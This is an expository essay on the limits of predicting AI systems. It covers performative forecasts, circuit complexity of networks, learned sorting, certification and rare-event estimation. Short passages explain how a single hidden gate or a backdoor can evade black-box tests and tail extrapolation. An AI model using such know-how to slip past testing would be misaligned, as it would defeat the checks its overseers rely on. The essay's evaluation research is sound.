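Simon's general argument for a single percentage can be made with just a graph of the result against the forecast. If the forecast is 0%, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 100%, the result can't be higher. If the result varies continuously with the forecast, the curve must therefore meet the line where the two are equal. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem serves the same purpose.

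This argument doesn't apply to the system that turns left or right, because its reaction to the forecast jumps. Announcing probabilities doesn't help if the system turns left whenever the announced probability of "left" is below 50% and right otherwise. But if it turns left with a probability of 100% minus the announced probability, a forecast of 50% is correct.

A crowd's response to a forecast can be almost continuous even if each member's response jumps. Suppose 10,000 drivers choose between a motorway and a side road, and each takes the motorway only if the motorway's forecast share of the traffic is below that driver's personal limit. If the limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a forecast of 50% is correct, because half of the drivers have limits above 50%. If all the drivers had the same limit, they would all switch at the same forecast, and the crowd would behave like a single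 defiant system.

In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as in traffic jams, from "trackers", who follow the crowd, as in bank runs. In the model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. If a significant share are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a correct public forecast may be possible even when a correct private one isn't.

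The 1954 theorem shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe the forecast. The theorem also assumes that reactions are continuous, and *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think that social reactions rarely are. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

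More than one forecast may also be correct. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an AI model that predicts falling share prices, which causes investors to sell and prices to fall. A prediction of stable prices might have come true as well, in which case the model's choice of forecast helps determine what happens.

A forecaster may have a reason to publish an incorrect forecast even when a correct one exists. Suppose an event's probability is 20% plus half of whatever probability the forecaster announces. The only correct forecast is 40%, which has an expected squared error of 0.24. Announcing 0% lowers the true probability to 20% and the expected squared error to 0.20, so a forecaster who is paid more for a smaller squared error should announce 0%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that such cases exist for every payment rule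 that would make honesty the best strategy if forecasts did not affect events.

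## What differs between a learned system and a classical program?

One line of ordinary code can make a program do something other than what was forecast, and most of the other obstacles to prediction described so far also affect handwritten software. If learned systems are especially unpredictable, some difference between them and handwritten software must explain why. The candidates are the information in their weights, their use of probabilities, their origin in training, and the gap between the networks that exist and those that training can find.

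### Each can become the other

A network is easy to write as a program, because a forward pass is only a few loops of simple arithmetic. Turning a program into a network takes more work. If a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU neurons can act as logic gates:

- a and b = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- a or b = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)
- not a = 1 − a

If a Turing machine runs for at most t steps on inputs of a given length, we can write out its run as a table of steps and tape cells, as in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Each entry depends only on the three entries above it, so a small group of gates can compute it, and about t² copies of this group compute the whole run. The resulting network is larger than the program, but only polynomially.

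The worst-case theorems also cover ordinary software. Rice's theorem is about programs in general. A ten-line program could replace the network that counts the true clauses of a formula, and deciding whether its count can reach m would still be NP-complete. Few people conclude from this that a payroll program is unpredictable in principle. If networks are harder to predict than payroll programs, it must be for a reason these theorems don't cover.

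### Weights as advice

Most classical algorithms are uniform, meaning that the same algorithm works for inputs of every size. *Machine Learning and Complexity*, an October 2025 post on the Computational Complexity blog, gives the example of Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes, which is the same for twenty junctions as for twenty million. Lance Fortnow of the Illinois Institute of Technology, who wrote the post, had long regarded non-uniformity as a technicality that rarely helps in practice, but neural networks changed his mind. Training is a long computation that developers carry out in advance, and its result is a fixed circuit.

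Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, gives three reasons for treating trained weights as advice:

- Training often takes months, while the finished model answers in seconds or minutes.
- The weights are a lossy compression of the training data.
- New weights give a model new abilities, so they change how it computes as well as what it has stored.

Advice can grow at most polynomially with the length of the input. Fortnow notes that the largest models have about a trillion weights and take about a million tokens as input, and a trillion is a million squared. This is only an analogy, because one model size and one input length aren't enough to establish a growth rate, and Fortnow urges caution about using these terms at a fixed input length.

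Hand-written software can also rely on long calculations done in advance. Chess programs use tables that give the correct result for every position with at most seven pieces. There are more than 400 trillion such positions, and the tables take up about 18 terabytes, nine times as much as a trillion 16-bit network weights. But the rules of chess determine what each entry should be, so the tables don't produce the kind of surprises people fear from networks.

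A large amount of stored information therefore doesn't by itself make a system unpredictable. A forecaster who has a network's weights also has the advice and can use it by running a forward pass. Lacking the weights is a serious obstacle, since the architecture alone reveals very little about the network's behaviour.

### How little is known about shallow circuits

Fortnow uses the complexity class TC⁰ as a rough model of a neural network. Its circuits contain threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. A problem is in TC⁰ if a family of these circuits solves it with polynomially many gates and a depth that stays below a fixed limit, however long the input is. Depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) compares depth to running time on an ideal, fully parallel computer.

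Two ReLU neurons make a threshold gate. If s of the inputs are 1, then

ReLU(s − k + 1) − ReLU(s − k)

is 1 when s is at least k and 0 otherwise. With five inputs, we can find out whether s is odd by computing five thresholds side by side and combining them as

[s ≥ 1] − [s ≥ 2] + [s ≥ 3] − [s ≥ 4] + [s ≥ 5],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. For s = 3 this gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for s = 4 it gives 0. Longer inputs need more gates but no extra depth.

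*Perfect diffusion is TC⁰* (2025) describes families of feedforward networks with a fixed number of layers as essentially TC⁰ circuits.

For transformers, the known limits depend on whether the weights may change with the input length. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) summarises the result that a transformer storing each number in about log n bits on inputs of length n is in a uniform version of TC⁰. Uniform here means that an algorithm with very little memory can construct the circuit for each length. Uniform TC⁰ is part of P, so no such transformer can solve a NEXP-complete problem in a single pass.

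Hardly anything is provable if developers may train new weights for each input length. Fortnow pointed out in 2025 that nobody could even rule out that non-uniform TC⁰ circuits can solve every problem in NEXP, although he would find it incredibly surprising if they could. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class in which circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, though *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes this as widely believed. If TC⁰ is smaller, constant-depth transformers can't reliably determine whether two points in an arbitrary graph are connected, according to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024).

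One reader of Fortnow's post questioned the post's model because each new frontier system seems to have more layers than the last. Fortnow conceded that asymptotic classes are hard to match with real systems. He had the impression that networks were becoming wider and shallower, though "shallow" still meant hundreds of layers.

A model that writes out its reasoning can also compute more than a single pass allows. A very shallow circuit can compute a Turing machine's next configuration from its current one, so a model that keeps writing down the latest configuration can carry out any polynomial-time computation. It could also write a program and run it. Very short notes don't help as much. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* proves that, under certain limits on precision, a constant-depth transformer with notes of logarithmic length stays within TC⁰.

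Stronger theorems about circuits would let us predict some of what a neural network can't do. For example, if we could prove that no circuit of a certain size breaks a certain cipher, we would know that no network of that size can break it in one pass, whatever its weights. Theorists can't yet prove such limits for neural networks or for computer chips, so the lack of proofs doesn't distinguish learned systems from classical programs.

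### Complexity treated as chance

Users expect most classical algorithms to be right every time, whereas a language model gives each possible next token a probability. Fortnow argues in a 2026 paper that much of the power of machine learning comes from not being required to be right every time.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of probability distribution over texts. A distribution is sampleable if an efficient program can turn random bits into texts with the right frequencies. It is computable if an efficient program can calculate the probabilities, including the total probability of all texts that come before a given one in alphabetical order. Predicting each next token amounts to having a computable distribution.

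Suppose a program picks two 300-digit primes at random and prints their product, followed by the primes themselves. The program is fast, so its output distribution is easy to sample. But if someone could calculate the probability of each next digit, they could work out the primes from the product alone. No known practical method can factorise a 600-digit number of this kind.

In Fortnow's model, training produces a distribution that is computable in P/poly and gives every text at least an exponentially small probability. The second condition reflects how networks turn scores into probabilities. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^z, which is never exactly zero. For example, scores of 3, 1 and −4 become 88%, 11.9% and 0.08%.

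Fortnow then considers what such a model can learn from a cryptographic pseudorandom generator. This is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has 1,000, at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings ever occur. With unlimited computing power, we could therefore describe each output in 256 bits. Yet any model of Fortnow's type that predicts the outputs at least as well as coin-flipping does must itself be almost identical to coin-flipping. The proof goes as follows:

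1. Let μ(x) be the probability that the model gives to a string x of n bits. Its surprise at x is log₂(1/μ(x)). Coin-flipping has a surprise of exactly n for every string.
2. By assumption, the model's average surprise at the generator's outputs is at most n.
3. An efficient program can calculate the surprise. If its average were noticeably different for truly random strings, it would provide a test that distinguishes them from the generator's outputs, and no such test exists.
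4. The average surprise at truly random strings is therefore at most n plus a negligible amount.
5. No model has an average below n on truly random strings, and only coin-flipping reaches n. The model must therefore be very close to coin-flipping.

The minimum probability keeps the surprise from becoming too large for the test in step 3. Without that condition, Fortnow can still show that the two distributions are statistically close. The theorem assumes that cryptographic generators exist, which nobody has proved.

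*Machine Learning and Complexity* compares the result to a coin flip, which people treat as random because the physics is too complicated to work out. A learner with limited resources likewise treats what it can't predict as random. The generator is an extreme case. Ordinary text mixes grammar that a model can learn with details, such as strangers' phone numbers, that it can only guess.

The classical program in this example is no easier to predict than the learned one. The generator is deterministic and may be only a few lines long, but without the seed nobody can efficiently guess its next bit correctly much more than half the time. The same is true of the model's next bit without the random draws. Someone with the seed can predict the generator exactly, as someone with the weights and the draws can predict the model. The frequency question is easier to answer for the model, because each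 forward pass gives the probabilities of the possible next tokens.

### A routine with a proof and a network without one

Both classical programs and trained networks exist for sorting a list of numbers. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) describes a classical method, insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and moves each to the left past every larger neighbour. In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the 3 moves past the 6 and the 4 and stops just after the 2.

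The proof that this always works relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the run. Here the invariant is that the numbers handled so far are in order:

- It is true at the start, because a single number is in order.
- It stays true, because each new number stops directly to the right of the first number that isn't larger.
- After the last number, the numbers handled so far are the whole list.

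Because the method only swaps neighbouring numbers, it never loses or duplicates one. The proof covers lists of every length, including lists that nobody will ever test.

A neural network can also be proved correct. The smaller of two numbers is a − ReLU(a − b) and the larger is b + ReLU(a − b), so a few neurons can put two numbers in order. *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Local Tasks* (2021) shows how to build networks that sort using fixed arrangements of such comparisons. By a classical theorem, an arrangement that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list of numbers. Testing such a network on all 65,536 lists of 16 zeros and ones therefore proves that it sorts every list of 16 numbers.

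The same paper had much less success with training. It found no meaningful way to search for networks that learn to sort more than five numbers from examples, and the smallest successful networks needed more than 50 attempts.

Transformers now learn to sort much more easily, but networks with perfect scores can use different methods. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with two attention layers on random lists of 16 different whole numbers. Some of the networks that reached 100% accuracy sorted just as well with the second attention layer removed, while others needed both layers. The networks that needed only the first layer failed on longer lists and on consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in random order, which the others could sort.

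Training was very unlikely to expose this weakness. In one of the experiments, the numbers range from 1 to 128. A random list of 16 such numbers is consecutive about once in 10¹⁸ cases, and training used only about 250 million lists. In longer lists, the numbers lie closer together, so small gaps that were rare during training become common.

The solution a network learned depended on its random starting weights, and the researchers could influence it by changing the scale of those weights. When both layers started at the same scale, 26% of the networks learned the two-layer solution. Raising the second layer's scale from 0.01 to 0.013 increased this share to 100%, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the one-layer solutions handled longer lists better, so preferring the more complex solution would have been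 a mistake there.

Showing a network the steps of an algorithm doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained a standard network on insertion sort, with the intermediate states as extra training targets, but the network learned a shortcut. After four steps, the researchers could already read the sorted order from its internal numbers for 32 of 64 lists, although insertion sort never finished before step 14.

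They then designed a network that must choose from a small set of discrete states after every step. Trained only on lists of 16 numbers, it reached 100% accuracy on lists of 64 and 128. This is a test result, not a proof, and achieving it took a lot of knowledge about the algorithm. Without extra training signals about the inner loop, the network failed even on lists of 16.

A learned system can be proved correct if its structure allows it. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017) trained networks on recursive algorithms, which repeatedly reduce a problem to smaller ones of the same kind. Such a network may face only finitely many situations at any step. If it passes a test set that covers all of them, it works on inputs of every length. The training set for one sorting algorithm contained four examples of five numbers each. The paper notes that images or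 speech may involve far too many situations to cover.

Most hand-written programs, like most learned systems, have no proof of correctness. In 2009, researchers completed one for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. But even without a proof, each part of a hand-written program usually has a purpose, and a programmer can often explain it. Training selects a learned system's weights for the results they produce, whether or not anyone can make sense of their structure.

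### Can a circuit work without a reason?

Some small circuits may do useful things for reasons that depend on mathematics centuries ahead of ours, or that have no concise proof at all. Training selects circuits that work, and nothing obvious biases it toward those whose success people can explain. If training finds such circuits, we may learn more by studying how it selects networks than by taking finished networks apart.

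Some finite facts do seem to be like this. A program can take an even number above 2 and try pairs of primes until it finds two that add up to it. Computers have checked that such a pair exists for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but no one knows a proof that avoids the checking. A beginner could write this program, so learned systems aren't the only ones that can work for unknown reasons.

Such pessimism is open to several objections. Complexity theory has few proofs even where specialists are confident, so the lack of a theory of circuits may reflect how young the field is. Complexity theory also concentrates on worst cases, whereas training may strongly favour simple functions, so inexplicable circuits could be common among all circuits but rare among trained ones. People can also sometimes make reliable general statements about a system's outputs even if its inner workings are too messy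 to follow.

Some evidence suggests that a learned system's behaviour can have a short explanation. A 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, cited by Gatmiry and colleagues, found that transformers able to handle longer inputs often contain compact, readable programs that are sufficient for their behaviour. But these transformers had learned a general method, and nobody knows how much of a large language model's behaviour has a short explanation.

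### Networks that exist but that training does not find

Even when a good network exists, training may not find it. Fortnow gives an example from cryptography. Suppose each training example is an encrypted block followed by the original text, and the secret key is always the same. A small network with the key in its weights could predict the original text perfectly. But an efficient training method that always found such networks would break the cipher.

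Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove a theorem about ReLU networks with a fixed architecture, meaning that developers choose the number of layers and neurons before training. With high probability, the following are all true for certain classification tasks:

- Some network with that architecture classifies all the training and test points correctly.
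- Every network with that architecture makes mistakes near at least q of these points, and a tiny change to at most two of the input numbers is enough to cause them.
- A network with a different architecture classifies all the points correctly and keeps its answers when the inputs change very slightly.

In these tasks, a fragile clue in the data happens to reveal the right answer. A network can score perfectly by using the clue, but a tiny change to the clue then makes it answer wrongly.

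The theorem requires a large amount of data. If the hidden layers have N₁, N₂, ... neurons, the number of points must be at least

(q × (N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) × ...)^(3/2),

multiplied by an unspecified constant. Leaving the constant aside, this is about 32,000 points for one layer of 100 neurons and q = 10. For ten such layers, it is more than 10³¹. Unless the constant is extraordinarily small, the theorem says nothing about deep networks trained on data sets of realistic size. It also shows only that such tasks exist, not that recognising photographs is one of them. Bastounis and colleagues don't regard the problem as insoluble, but they argue that the size of the network has to vary with the data.

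When the theorem's conditions hold, we know before training that any network of that size will make mistakes near at least q of the points.

Their second theorem is about computability. For some training sets, a network with almost the lowest possible training error exists, but no algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute its outputs with a probability of success above one half. The algorithm can obtain the data to any desired accuracy, but never exactly. For example, suppose the right output is 0 if a certain number is exactly 0, and 1 if it is even slightly larger. After reading a thousand zeros behind the decimal point, an algorithm still can't rule out a nonzero digit later, so eventually it has to guess.

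Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, had already proved a similar result about reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, as medical scanners do. In the preprint, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the result depends on how many digits of the answer have to be right. For any K above 2, there are tasks for which an accurate network exists and all three rows of this table hold:

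| Digits required | Can an algorithm produce the network? |
|---|---|
| K | not with a probability above one half |
| K − 1 | yes, but there is no limit on how much training data it may need |
| K − 2 | yes, with a small, fixed amount of training data |

In a numerical test on three sets of tasks, trained networks had errors of up to about 0.3, 0.003 and 0.000003. The decimal digit that algorithms can't get right may therefore be the first or the sixth, and an error in the sixth rarely matters.

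The preprint also gives an algorithm that constructs accurate and stable networks when the measurements meet a further condition. Roughly, two clearly different images of the expected kind must not produce almost the same measurements. Some standard sampling methods in medical imaging meet this condition with high probability.

The University of Cambridge linked this work to Turing and Gödel, but according to the preprint, the results hold even for machines that can solve the halting problem. This suggests that the obstacle is missing information about the data rather than a lack of computing power.

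*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) reports that, for one type of shallow network, no algorithm can always find the weights that minimise the training error, even approximately. It adds that this doesn't rule out approximating the function the network computes, and only the function matters for prediction.

These theorems affect forecasts made before training, but they don't make an existing network harder to predict. Even if a developer knows that a stable network exists and aims for stability, they can't infer from this that the trained network will be stable.

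### Which differences matter for prediction

A hand-built sorting network and a trained one can have the same number of layers, neurons and weights, and take the same time to run. The difference is that somebody knows why the hand-built one works, and can therefore prove what it does on every list.

The same difference can arise between two copies of a classical program. Suppose a company loses the source code and documentation of its payroll program and keeps only the machine code. It can still calculate next month's salaries as easily as before, but it will find it much harder to check that the program never underpays anyone, although the program hasn't changed. The difficulty of answering a question about all inputs therefore depends on how much people know about a system's structure, and training usually leaves them knowing little about it.

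The other differences are mostly problems of missing information. Non-uniformity is a problem for a forecaster who doesn't have the weights, and randomness is a problem for one who doesn't have the random draws. Both also occur in ordinary software.

The lack of a specification is harder to remedy than the lack of knowledge about a network's structure. Even developers who understood the structure completely couldn't prove that the network recognises every dog, because there is no exact statement to prove. They can still measure how often its answers match people's.

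## What can be predicted by testing and estimation instead of proof?

To measure how often a dog classifier agrees with people, we need only photographs and someone to label them. We can approach any question about frequency the same way, by running the system on typical inputs, judging the answers and counting the failures.

### What a clean test shows

An office manager picks 3,000 legitimate emails at random, and the spam filter misfiles none of them. Let p be the probability that the filter misfiles a randomly chosen legitimate email. The probability that it handles n of them without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance, we solve

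(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 emails, the bound is 0.1%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. This is what it means to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
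|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights or the number of possible inputs. Nobody can run the medical network on all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of answers, but testing it on 3,000 random patients bounds its failure rate as tightly as it would for a network with 20 inputs. NP-hardness doesn't prevent this kind of estimate, but rare failures are hard to rule out. Bounding the failure rate at one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure.

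The limit also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Suppose the filter misfiles every invoice in a foreign currency, and one legitimate email in 10,000 is such an invoice. A test of 3,000 emails will contain none of them about 74% of the time. If the company starts trading abroad and these invoices grow to 1% of its legitimate emails, the filter will misfile that 1%, which is ten times the limit. Someone who chooses inputs to make the system fail can push the rate higher.

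### Certifying a system from examples

Tests can sometimes also show what a system does on every input, if we know enough about what kind of system it is. Suppose a bank approves loans at or above some minimum score, and scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100. If the bank rejects an applicant with a score of 59 and accepts one with 60, we know its decision for every score. But if the rule may have one exception, a score where the bank does the opposite, we have to test all 101 scores, because any untested score could be the exception.

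Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, study this effect in circuits and networks. They call a set of labelled examples a certificate for a function if no other function in a stated class gives the same answers on all of them. They prove that adding one gate to the circuits in the class can make the smallest certificate exponentially larger. For threshold circuits with a depth of at least two, the proof works as follows:

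1. Take a circuit with n yes-or-no inputs, and pick one of its 2ⁿ possible inputs.
2. Add a gate that outputs 1 on exactly that input and 0 on all others.
3. Connect this gate to the output gate with a weight large enough to override everything else and force the wrong answer.
4. The altered circuit differs from the original on one input only, so only a test on that input can rule it out.

There are 2ⁿ such altered circuits and each test rules out one of them, so the certificate has to include every possible input. Without the extra gate, some functions have certificates of only polynomial size. For an idealised kind of transformer, adding one attention head in the last layer and six numbers at each position has the same effect as adding the gate.

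Unlike an NP-hardness theorem, this result covers every function that the smaller circuits can compute, not just the worst cases. However, it assumes the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Someone with the circuit diagram can look for the extra gate. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also leave open whether training favours some functions strongly enough to make certification easier in practice.

Allowing mistakes helps only if we count them as a share of all inputs. A certificate that guarantees at most polynomially many wrong answers must still be exponentially large, but if we accept a fixed error rate, it needs only a polynomial number of well-chosen examples. For a circuit with 300 inputs, however, an error rate of 0.1% allows about 2 × 10⁸⁷ wrong answers.

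### Adders that passed every check

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained small transformers to decide whether a proposed total for two binary numbers was right. During training, the transformers also received the carries and the intermediate sums.

The researchers trained 150 networks for each of three number lengths. To qualify for the final test, a network had to pass two checks without error, one on training pairs and one on validation pairs. Each check covered up to 20,000 pairs of numbers, testing each pair with its correct total and with every total that differs from it in one bit. The final test did the same for a quarter of all possible pairs, which the networks had not seen.

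| Length of the numbers | Test inputs | Networks with errors | Median errors in these networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

A faulty 12-bit network with the median number of errors fails on about one test input in 3.8 million, so a test on 3,000 random inputs would miss the fault more than 99.9% of the time.

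The networks rarely failed on the same inputs. At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty networks had an error in common. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten networks, but a tester choosing at random would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of catching them all. A smaller test set focused on inputs where errors were likely, containing only the correct total and versions of it with changes to the three highest bits. It included 80% of the inputs on which 12-bit networks failed, but one faulty network made no errors on it.

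Errors that don't coincide are bad for a tester, but they help a user who can run several networks. A majority vote of any three of the 10-bit networks would be right on every test input, since at most one of the three is wrong on each input.

The experiment also measures how often a behaviour occurs over repeated training runs. Since 44 of 150 networks had errors at 12 bits, the chance that another network trained in the same way will have errors is probably between 23% and 37%. This estimate can help a developer decide whether to trust the method, but it doesn't predict which sums the next network will get wrong.

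### Extrapolating from near misses

Even when a test produces no failures to count, a tester can record how close each run came to one, because a language model gives every possible output a probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolates from the highest values in a test.

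Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Of 10,000 test queries, 100 have an elicitation probability above one in a million, ten above one in 100,000, and one above one in 10,000. Raising the threshold tenfold makes such queries ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, about one query in a million will have an elicitation probability above 1%, so we should expect about ten of them in ten million uses, although the test contained none.

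The researchers tested their forecasts on cases of this kind, where the queries were too rare to expect even one in the test set. So that they had something to measure, they used the probabilities of particular keywords in harmful answers. They report that the forecasts worked in all their settings. The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. The better method used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, underestimated the most extreme queries only moderately, but this made its forecasts of frequency far too low.

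Extrapolation also requires rare failures to be extreme versions of common near misses, which a backdoor's failures need not be. The altered circuits in the certification proof give the same output as the original on every input but one, so ordinary inputs produce no near misses to extrapolate from.

### Combining the parts of a rare event

Another approach uses the network's internal numbers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a small transformer would choose a particular rare token. One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having favored those inputs. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero.

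Their alternative doesn't need an example of the rare event. It splits the numbers in the network's last layer into two parts, one that directly favours the token and one for everything else, then recombines parts from different inputs. Suppose the token appears only if both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in a thousand inputs. A sample of 3,000 inputs will contain about three unusual values of each part, but probably never both together. Pairing every first part with every second part gives nine million combinations, and both parts are unusual in about nine of them, so the estimate is one in a million.

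This is right only if the two parts are independent. If something in the network prevents them from being unusual at the same time, the method predicts failures that never happen. In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling was more accurate than recombination, and both beat plain sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) looked at tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while recombination tended to overestimate. The paper also criticises the earlier evaluation for adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

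Their own method splits a rare event into steps. If a tenth of all cases pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on, six steps lead to an event with a probability of one in a million, and each step is common enough to measure. At every step, the method discards the cases below the threshold, copies the others and changes the copies slightly at random, while keeping them typical of the network's internal numbers. It judges what is typical using a distribution fitted to a sample, so an error in that distribution carries over to the estimate.

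Which method is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate p of a true probability q with the formula

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 points for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Recombination can win under this scoring because it tends to overestimate. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did better on transformers with one and four layers and roughly tied on those with two. A safety inspector might reasonably prefer recombination, while an engineer who has to investigate every alarm might prefer the new method.

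These results are for small transformers and for one well-defined event, a particular token getting the highest score. "The model helps someone commit a crime" is not an event of this kind, because many different texts would count as helping.

### Estimating from the weights alone

The methods above all start from a sample of inputs. In an October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes how the team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, then turned to simpler networks and a more ambitious goal. The center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the idea behind this goal the matching sampling principle. Roughly, analysing a network's weights should let us estimate whatever we can estimate by running it on random inputs, and at least as well.

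In the Alignment Research Center's sense, a "mechanistic" estimate never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones already checked. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 scores of 1 and 480 of −1. Sampling would give an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04, for all the numbers. A mechanistic estimate counts the 1,000 checked scores and assumes that the rest cancel out, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The second estimate is much closer because the true average is very near zero, but it could be terrible if the unchecked scores didn't cancel out.

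For a small network, we can calculate the average output exactly without running the network. Let the two inputs of the two-neuron network be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their difference is then normal with variance 2. The average of ReLU(z) for a normal z with mean 0 and standard deviation s is s/√(2π). Here s is √2, so each neuron averages about 0.564 and the network's output averages about 1.128. An estimate from running the network on 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.009.

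Deeper networks are harder because the values are no longer normally distributed after the first ReLU layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the values in each layer by their cumulants. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain feed-forward network.) The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from normal. The algorithm calculates how each layer changes the cumulants up to a chosen order and ignores the higher ones.

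The algorithms were compared with sampling on networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer, using the same number of arithmetic operations. Their mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The algorithms also often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised them.

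The advantage was largest for rare events. In one test, the algorithm estimated the probability that a certain value in the network would exceed 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. A sample of 5,695 inputs would usually contain no such event, and Wu and colleagues note that sampling is then worse than guessing zero. The algorithm outperformed all the alternatives until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

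All of this applies to untrained networks. Random weights tend to cancel out, which makes the higher cumulants small. Training can make particular ones important, and the algorithm doesn't identify which. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that good estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models". The contest, which the Center organised with AIcrowd and which had a $100,000 prize pool, therefore also used random networks and focused on the problem of depth. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final round used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and had a deadline of 17 October 2026.

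The Center hopes to give the algorithm advice about the structure that training has added, and to update this advice after every training step. The finished weights alone may not reveal this structure, which is one reason to follow the training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that anyone with limited computing power can learn nothing from its text beyond its inputs and outputs. Analysing the weights of a network scrambled in this way would be no better than testing it. "A Mike's-Eye View" admits that the Center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding and using such structure.

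If the plan worked, developers could train a network to lower the estimated probability of a disaster that had never occurred in testing. So far, Wu and colleagues have used their estimates to train one very small network to imitate another. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### Does every surprising regularity have a reason?

The Alignment Research Center's plan assumes that a network's surprising behaviour always has an explanation in its structure. This assumption could be false, because training might find circuits that work for no statable reason. In 2025 the Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned the assumption into a mathematical conjecture.

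The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Such a circuit C has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For a random circuit, this would be an extreme coincidence. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. We should therefore expect about 1,024 such cases, and the probability of there being none is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

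Some circuits do have the property, for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind, and that a short text can express it. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time checking program V that receives a circuit and a piece of advice, such that

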